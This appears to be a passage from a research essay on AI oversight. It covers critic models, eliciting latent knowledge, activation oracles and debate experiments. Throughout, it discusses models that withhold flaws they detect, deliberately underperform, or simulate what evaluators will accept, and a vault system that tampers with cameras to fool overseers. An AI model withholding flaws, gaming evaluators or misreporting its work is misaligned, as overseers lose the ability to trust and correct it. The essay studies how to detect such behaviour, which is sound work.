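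More specific evidence could help settle whether the critic is withholding flaws. Suppose it names many of the missing flaws when told that an expert will also check the answers, but not when simply told to be careful. If this result is six times as likely under withholding as under any other explanation, the probability of withholding rises from 7% to 31%.

### What the tests cannot separate

The calculation assumes that the gap has a single cause. But a gap of 25 points might shrink by ten after better prompting and by eight after regrading, leaving seven points unexplained. No single explanation would then account for the whole gap, so researchers should estimate the probability of each explanation separately for each kind of flaw.

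Causes can also mask one another. Suppose a critic withholds a flaw that graders would wrongly reject anyway. Regrading can't reveal the grading error, because there is no critique to regrade. Changing the incentive gets the critic to report the flaw, but the original graders reject the critique, so the change seems to have no effect. Each test on its own appears to rule out a correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the better grading in place while they change the incentive.

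Different explanations can fit the same result. If an expert accepts a critique that ordinary graders rejected, the graders may have made a mistake, or they may lack the knowledge to check it. Giving the same graders more time and a fuller explanation would help distinguish these cases, but a grader who then accepts the critique may have been persuaded without understanding it. Similarly, if a model mentions a flaw only after a better prompt, the first prompt may have been inadequate, or the model may have omitted the flaw out of habit. This distinction matters less in practice because the same remedy works for both.

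The hardest case is a model that withholds a flaw under every condition the researchers try. It never names the flaw in any sample, doesn't respond to changed incentives because it doesn't believe they are real, and gives wrong locations when asked. A model that can't state the flaw would produce similar results. Training on good critiques might distinguish the two, but nobody can write such critiques for flaws that only the model detects. The failed audits for deliberate underperformance suggest that researchers shouldn't expect to recognize a model that withholds flaws by reading its outputs.

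## What each outcome implies for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem. Critique training addresses part of it, because a critique is a report of something the model has detected. But a model may report every flaw that people can check and still leave out flaws that they can't.

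### A guarded diamond and two reporters

In the main example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. People judge only the footage because many action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. The search may therefore choose actions that tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

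To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough for people to reject the plan, even if they never learned how the tampering worked.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as clumsy tampering that anyone would notice. At least two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

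- The direct translator converts the predictor's own account of events into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

When tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Both have the same loss on every correctly labeled training case, so training doesn't favor either one based on its answers. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it makes the same mistakes.

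The direct translator must also match the predictor's concepts to ours, which may be easy. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator only has to find the point where the diamond is and look up which description fits.

But a model might predict events from the behavior of atoms, without a concept of a diamond, or from principles about society that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about messy cases, where people might not recognize the model's internal structures as concepts.

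*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a training method on the basis of one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely that situation is. Its counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would usually fail.

### Why a reward for accepted critiques fits both

A critic trained on evaluators' judgements could also be a translator critic, which names the flaws the model detects, or a simulator critic, which names whatever it expects the evaluator to accept as a flaw.

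| Answer under review | Translator critic | Simulator critic | Which earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a flaw the evaluator can confirm | Names the flaw | Names the flaw | Neither |
| Has a flaw the evaluator can't confirm | Names the flaw, and the evaluator rejects it | Makes a minor complaint that the evaluator accepts | Simulator critic |
| Is sound but looks wrong to the evaluator | Has no real flaw to name | Names the apparent flaw | Simulator critic |

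The two critics score equally well if developers train only on cases that evaluators judge correctly, but the simulator critic scores higher if the training includes cases that evaluators get wrong. Meta-verification can remove the reward for invented flaws, but only when the meta-verifier recognizes that they are invented.

Critiques have an advantage over the reporter's yes-or-no answers because a critique can change what the evaluator can confirm. Someone watching the vault's footage might see nothing wrong until a critic mentions that the diamond casts no shadow. Even a simulator critic would mention the shadow, since the evaluator would accept the point after looking again. The two critics differ only on flaws that people can't confirm even with the critic's best explanation.

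Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate could train AI assistants to do science and honestly explain their findings to people. They still found a counterexample to relying on such explanations, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people understand. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold may need far less training than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A vault system might similarly learn to corrupt a computer's memory through physical effects that no person understands, and explaining those effects could take more computation than developers have.

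### The assumption about generalization

Even if training closed the gap on every flaw that people can check, this would not show that the model will also report flaws they can't check. That conclusion assumes that the model's critiques depend on what it detects rather than on what evaluators would accept, even when the two differ. Success on checkable flaws can't confirm the assumption, because on those flaws the two agree.

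One argument for expecting a direct translator is that the model has already worked out what is wrong, so putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Training that penalizes complexity might favor the translator because it needs only a mapping for the concepts in the question, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the footage.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator's complexity grows with the predictor, while the human simulator's complexity depends on people. For a large enough predictor, simulating people may be simpler than translating. This objection seems especially serious for language models, which have learned to predict human writing and so may already contain much of what a simulator needs.

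Penalizing computation looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and a translator can reuse that inference, while a simulator also has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever enough training set might make this advantage decisive. They couldn't rule out a simulator whose inferences took little computation on every training case, but they considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

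Another approach is to compare answers across cases. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is visible, but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, people may suspect that it is reporting only what they could see. But a simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal, which rewards a reporter if its answers change when the real situation changes but the footage doesn't. This reward might also favor a reporter whose answers vary with an irrelevant hidden detail.

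Some experimental evidence also counts against the assumption. The small model in Yue and Vance's experiment learned its judge's blind spot as a general rule and applied it to answers that weren't in its training data. But the judge's errors were part of the training signal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every training label is correct.

Researchers could test the assumption by training a critic only on flaws that novices can confirm, then checking whether it names flaws that only experts can confirm. If it does, it isn't just simulating novices, but it could still be simulating a better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the vault's camera. An operator exploits weakness 9 and labels the result as tampering, while an observer considers only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and notices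 nothing.

A reporter that simulated the observer would get this case wrong. One that simulated a person checking all 100 weaknesses would get it right, but would still miss an attack that no person could think of. Success with experts' flaws would therefore support the assumption more strongly for flaws slightly beyond what people can check than for flaws far beyond it.

### How a zero gap can hide a complete failure

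The gap also does not reveal flaws that both the detector and the critic miss. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs have a known type of security vulnerability and another 100 have a type that nobody has discovered. Labelers mark the 200 as flawed and the other 800 as safe. A detector that has learned these labels perfectly flags the 200, and the critic explains all 200, so the gap is zero. If researchers later discovered the other 100 vulnerabilities and rescored both, the gap would still be zero, because each would have found 200 of the 300 vulnerable programs.

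The model may have the information needed to recognize an undiscovered vulnerability. For instance, it might correctly predict that a certain input would expose a password. But training doesn't reward the detector for using this information, since flagging programs with undiscovered vulnerabilities would increase its training loss. Leike's argument that a detector can draw on information anywhere in the network applies only to information that helps predict the labels.

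Saunders and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on flawed labels may come to favor misleading answers. Developers who use it to choose between answers would then select misleading ones. This could happen even if the model that writes the answers couldn't easily mislead on its own.

A critic might still point out the undiscovered vulnerability, because a programmer could confirm it from a description. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict which critiques people find helpful could learn this and favor the new critique. If the critic then explained all 300 vulnerabilities while the detector still flagged 200, the gap would be about −33 percentage points. This negative gap would be a good result, and training the critic to agree with the detector would lose the additional vulnerabilities it found.

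This can work only if the critic produces the critique. Saunders and colleagues thought their model, which had learned by imitation, was unlikely to write critiques that no labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning might do better, as long as such critiques appear in some of the model's samples.

People also have to be able to confirm a critique. A programmer could run an attack on a test machine and see the password appear without understanding why the attack works. The owner of the vault has no similar test if the tampering fools every sensor.

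### What each explanation of a gap means for ELK

An under-elicited critique is the easy case of eliciting latent knowledge. The model can already describe the flaw and people can recognize it, so a better prompt or more samples can elicit the critique, and people can confirm that this worked. Success shows that the model's concepts match ours well enough for those flaws, but it is weak evidence about flaws where the concepts may not match.

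Saunders and colleagues, citing the 2021 report, warn that flaws a model can detect but can't articulate may be a core difficulty of alignment. But ELK, at least in the narrow form that Christiano and colleagues focus on, requires only true answers to straightforward questions rather than critiques, so a trustworthy detector could be enough even if the gap stayed wide. Without a critique to check, though, people can't easily tell whether the detector is trustworthy, because "flawed" could be the model's own conclusion or its prediction of what labelers would conclude.

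If a model withholds critiques of flaws it can detect, ELK becomes a question of incentives. A human simulator can look like a model keeping a secret, because it reports that the diamond is safe when the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. It can do this without any motive to hide the truth, since training rewarded the answers people would give. Correct labels would change the incentive, but developers don't have them for cases that fool people.

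Eliciting knowledge is even harder when a model withholds flaws to serve a goal, because the model may also try to defeat the elicitation. Christiano and colleagues treated goal-pursuing models as a separate problem from matching a model's concepts to human ones, and they had only a rough hope for solving it.

A mismeasured gap is not evidence of latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. If a detector flags a summary because it responds to a careless labeler's style, that flag doesn't show that the model knows what is wrong with the summary. The model may know, but researchers would need other evidence to show it.

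### Reading answers from activations

When a model's own words are unreliable, researchers can try to read its activations. A probe answers one question that the researchers chose in advance, and the Jacobian lens lists single words that the model is ready to say. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead fine-tuned language models to answer any question about activations in ordinary sentences. The method works as follows:

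1. The target model, the one under study, reads a text, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They give the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the target or of the model it came from, a prompt with placeholder symbols and a question, such as "What is the secret word?"
3. At each placeholder, they add one of the recorded activations to the oracle's own.
4. The oracle answers the question.

In the third step, they scale each recorded vector v to the length of the oracle's vector h:

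h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions in the target's prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, although the oracles had never been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The oracles recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that used only the target model's text.

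Oracles recovered much less in another test. The researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favorite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open-weight models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. So even if an oracle finds no sign of a flaw, the model may still know about the flaw and may even be able to state it.

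A correct answer from an oracle can be misleading too. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion. An oracle given the activations of a model reading the proof about circles might reconstruct the proof and find the gap itself. Its answer would help the overseer but would not show that the original model had detected the gap.

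Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions and making three other changes raised the oracle's score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the capability gains as marginal, although the answers became more specific.

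Oracles also make things up, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues found that asking repeatedly helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they drew ten answers and kept only words that at least eight agreed on, they had an answer for just 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were correct. Per 100 items, this reduces wrong answers from about 53 to one, but also reduces right answers from about 47 to 18. But agreement doesn't protect against systematic errors, since an oracle that simulated a human reader would give the same wrong answer every time.

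Poor evaluation can also make an oracle look worse than it is. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, an oracle built on a Qwen model had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, because it usually answered "No" whatever the question. This is much like the Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem. But the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83.

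An activation oracle is a reporter in the sense of the 2021 eliciting latent knowledge problem. Some of its training questions are about whether a statement is true, and their labels come from what people already know. An oracle can fit those labels either by reading the target's beliefs or by working out what people would say.

Natural language autoencoders use no human labels in their main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The pair's reward rises as the reconstruction gets closer to the original, so predicting what a person would believe raises the reward only if it helps with the reconstruction.

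But this reward doesn't require the words to have their ordinary meanings. The two models could in principle develop a code in which "garden" stands for something unrelated to gardens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. They also report that AI agents equipped with the method outperformed baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

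In the secret-keeping and misalignment tests, the researchers knew what the methods should find because they had put it there. When only the model has detected a flaw, they have no known answer to check against, so they must either assume that the method still works or confirm its answer another way. Sometimes they can confirm it. If an oracle reports that a program mishandles memory, for example, a programmer can check the code for the error without trusting the oracle.

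## How much better oversight could become if the gap closed

Even if a model explained every flaw it detects, an overseer would benefit only from explanations of flaws they would otherwise have missed. Headroom is how much more accurate an overseer would become if critiques conveyed everything the model detects.

In the running example, the detector flags 80 of 100 flawed answers and the critic names a real flaw in 55. The detector flags 33 answers for which the critic gives no valid critique, and both miss 12. Suppose the overseer accepts nine in ten valid critiques and finds no flaws without help.

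| | Flaws with a valid critique | Flaws the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 55 | 49.5 |
| The critic also explains all 33 | 88 | 79.2 |
| 13 of the 33 flags rest on irrelevant cues, and the critic explains the other 20 | 75 | 67.5 |

The room for improvement is therefore 29.7 flaws per 100 if all 33 flags reflect flaws the model detected, or 18 if 13 of them come from something else, such as writing style. The 25-point gap doesn't measure this room for improvement. Better elicitation won't help with the 12 flaws that the model neither detects nor explains, because catching those requires a more capable model.

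Headroom also shrinks if the overseer can find some flaws without help. If m is the number of newly explained flaws, a is the share of valid critiques the overseer accepts, and u is the share of those flaws they would have found anyway, then

headroom = m × a × (1 − u),

assuming that the overseer is equally likely to accept a critique whether or not they would have found the flaw. With u = 0.4, the 29.7 falls to 17.8.

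Overall accuracy also depends on how the overseer judges sound answers. If the test includes 100 of them, catching 29.7 more flaws raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points. But the detector will also flag some sound answers, and a critic that produces a justification for every flag will make false complaints about them. If the overseer accepts five of these complaints, the improvement falls to about 12 points.

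### What each explanation is worth fixing

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better prompting would bring out ten of the 20 additional real flaws the critic could explain if the gap closed. Of the other ten, the critic can't put six into words and withholds four. If people accept nine in ten critiques, better prompting would catch nine more flaws. It is also the easiest investment to evaluate, because people can check the new critiques.

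Better measurement wouldn't catch any of the 13 flaws that were flagged because of irrelevant cues, but it would stop developers from trying to elicit explanations that don't exist. If graders had instead rejected valid critiques, the problem could affect oversight directly, since real overseers may reject the same critiques. Clearer critiques or better-informed overseers would then be worth pursuing.

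Measurement errors can make critiques look harmful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tests and task descriptions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should have produced ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs, which the judge accepted and the test rejected. A later review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

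For the six flaws that the model can't put into words, developers would have to develop other ways to convey what it detects, such as probabilities, worked examples or readings of its activations. The nine-in-ten rate doesn't apply to these flaws because the overseer has no critique to accept, so the benefit depends on how far the overseer can trust the method used.

To get a model to report the flaws it withholds, developers would invest in changing its incentives and training it against concealment. The count of four may understate the importance of these flaws if the model withholds strategically, because one hidden backdoor can do more damage than ten details omitted from summaries.

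### Assisted labelers found more flaws in summaries

The acceptance rate in these calculations is invented, but several experiments have measured whether critiques help. Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a summary of a long passage and asked them to write as many critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. In the assisted condition, labelers also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect.

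Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Labelers could have reached these numbers by accepting false critiques, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the results. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of critiques that were valid barely changed.

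This result was likely because the critics received the whole passage, while the labelers had reason to skip parts of it. A critique could therefore point to something the labeler hadn't read. Labelers also found more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier test, they averaged 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

But the biggest increase was in minor flaws, and people need only about ten minutes to judge a summary, so OpenAI didn't consider the task difficult. The critiques may have mostly made up for limited attention. Even with assistance, labelers missed 55% of the planted flaws. Closing the gap might have helped if the right critique wasn't among the eight critiques, but a better critic would have made less difference if labelers saw the right critique and ignored it.

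Saunders and colleagues first had labelers do a different task, comparing answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single labeler's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. Good enough critiques can therefore help people compare answers. However, the test couldn't fully measure the value of a critique that identified a flaw most unassisted people miss, because the judgment treated as correct wouldn't account for that flaw.

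### Why CriticGPT didn't help people choose between programs

McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques help people list flaws. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. But critiques did not help significantly on a harder test using competition programming problems.

For each problem, the researchers sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and couldn't run the code. With assistance, they also saw one model-written critique of each solution. The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model without the search over candidate critiques that the researchers added later.

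McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was disadvantaged because it used less computation. They had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic got a single attempt at each solution. It couldn't find the bugs in these pairs. In the running example, these bugs would probably be among the 12 flaws that the model neither detects nor explains. The contractors had plenty of room to improve, since their accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, but the critic gave them little useful information. The experiment didn't measure whether a detector could have distinguished the programs, so we can't say how much closing the gap would have helped.

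The two tasks also reward different things. A labeler listing flaws in a summary gets credit for any valid critique, however minor. A contractor choosing between programs needs to know about the bug that makes one of them fail, and a false objection to the passing program can lead them to the wrong choice. Suppose contractors choose correctly 60% of the time without help, and the critiques reveal the decisive bug in 5% of pairs. Accuracy rises only to

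0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62,

and that is before subtracting the harm from false objections. A small experiment could easily miss a two-point improvement.

### When critics help weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested critiques on competition code again, with newer models and language models as judges. A stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The judge sees the full problem and answer in both cases, so the critic can't help just by revealing hidden text.

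The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for correct answers and its F1 score for incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

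| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

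The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The paper proposes that debate helps when the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the unaided judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

The judges that deferred treated the critic's position as testimony and summarized it, so the critique gave them little more than a bare verdict would have. Their scores didn't fall, because the critics were about as accurate as the judges. Deferring in the same way to a dishonest or less accurate critic would make oversight less reliable.

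In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. This fits the idea that what the critic detects limits what the overseer can gain. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often under debate than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often, so fabricated objections from critics were not a large problem here. The critic's agreement could also help. Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept correct puzzle answers when it saw only the answer, and the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate for them by 33 points.

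Judges sometimes fabricated objections themselves. The original prompt told them to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example independently. In a sample of rounds where the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled a proposer and critic who agreed, it tended to invent counterexamples, often because of arithmetic mistakes. When the researchers removed these instructions, the judge's consultancy score rose by about 8 points and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3. So about half of the original gain came from a prompt that lowered the baseline score. However, gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because the model produced more verdicts in the wrong format.

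The gain from debate also shrank with a stronger judge, from 14.0 points to 3.3. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, under the original prompt, raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.805 but left the debate score at about 0.84. This is the effect of u in the headroom formula, since a judge that can find more flaws alone has less to gain from critiques.

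These results look much better than CriticGPT's on competition code, but the age of the models wasn't the only difference between the tests. Here the judges weren't people, they judged one program at a time, and nobody had selected the incorrect programs for being hard to tell from correct ones. The critic's first statement provided the whole benefit. In the successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. An overseer may therefore need only one good critique, at least for labeling an answer rather than training the debaters.

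### Critiques that help the stronger model directly

A critique may also improve an answer without helping anyone judge it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic didn't have to know the right answer to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition.

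| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The AIME test had 60 problems, so the gain there is two more correct answers. The IFEval gain is much larger, but there is no baseline in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the model rereading the instructions.

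Another result makes this more likely. The researchers looked for critiques that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Where they found one for a question, they reused it on all 16 of the model's answers to that question. On IFEval, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16 still rose from 77.8% to 88.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the share fell slightly, from 83.8% to 83.3%, while reusing a critique that had led the model to correct a wrong answer raised it to 92.4%. The content of the critique seems to matter more when the task requires knowledge than when the model just has to follow instructions it can reread.

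Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave without critiques as it would with them, by moving its predictions at each word toward those it would make if it could see the critique. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, and from 38.2% to 42.7% on GPQA questions held out from training. The higher figures are the best from any point in training, and by the last round GPQA accuracy had fallen to 39.3%.

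A bigger limitation for oversight is that the method trains only on critiques followed by a correct revised answer, and checking this requires having the answers. That filter isn't available on a task where nobody can check the final answer. The method also relies on the strong model to act on the critique. This could work well if the model failed to use something it knows, but a model that hides flaws to serve an aim could ignore the critique or revise only what its overseer would notice.

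### Training on the detector's verdict

If detection is better than critique, developers could skip the critiques and reward a model for answers that the detector classifies as sound. Saunders and colleagues raise this option in a discussion they label highly speculative. In the running example, a reward based on critiques that the overseer accepts would penalize 49.5 of the 100 flawed answers, while one based on the detector's verdicts would penalize 80. A critique-based reward can't discourage a flaw that the critic never explains, so the model may never learn to produce the better answer even if it is able to.

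Their experiments also give some support to using verdicts. The model's detection scores distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones better than its scores for its own critiques did, so they conclude that a simple form of debate might give a worse training signal on this task than ordinary labels of which answers are flawed. When they selected the best answer using critiques that people had checked, choosing among eight answers may have worked worse than choosing among four, although the results were noisy. If so, stronger selection for answers that survive critique can start to favor answers whose flaws the critic misses.

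The summaries may have been an unusually favorable case for verdicts. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the labels used to train their detector contained mostly random errors from occasional carelessness, which average out with enough data. If misleading answers fooled labelers in a consistent way, the detector would learn the same mistake, and critiques could help more by showing people what they had missed.

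The main objection to training on verdicts is that nobody can inspect the basis for a verdict. Suppose the detector raises 13 of its flags because of a writing style that careless labelers share. A model trained to avoid flags can change its style and leave the flaws in place. The reward then rises, and the detector no longer catches those 13 answers. If the detector had to give a reason for each flag, an overseer would see that the reason was style and reject it.

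The same discussion cites Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought, who argue for training systems to follow steps people can understand instead of training them directly on outcomes. Saunders and colleagues add that developers will be tempted to substitute a convenient proxy when the real outcome is expensive or slow to observe, as it is for long projects. They think it could be important to start improving methods people can follow, even if those methods currently work less well.

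One reply is that critiques don't guarantee inspection either. The deferring judges often didn't check the critiques they were given, and plausible explanations can make judges more lenient without making them more accurate. Developers can also plant new flaws and remove suspected cues to test a detector they don't understand. A detector that keeps passing such tests may deserve more trust than a critic whose objections nobody checks.

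This reply works best for flaws that people can recognize once they know where to look. Tests with planted flaws can't show how the detector handles flaws that nobody knows how to plant. Developers would also have to keep testing the detector throughout training, as the model's answers change. Relying on the detector alone would still miss the eight flaws in the running example that only the critic caught.

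A safer use of the verdicts is to decide which answers people should examine more closely. Suppose there are also 100 sound answers, and the detector wrongly flags 15 of them. Without the detector, an expert looking for flaws that the critic hadn't explained would have to read 145 answers, 45 of them flawed. If they read only the flagged ones, they would read 48 answers, 33 of them flawed, and so cover almost three quarters of the unexplained flaws while reading a third as many answers. Even a flag that rests on writing style is useful here, because the expert judges the answer for themselves, and the model gets no reward for changing its style to avoid the flag.
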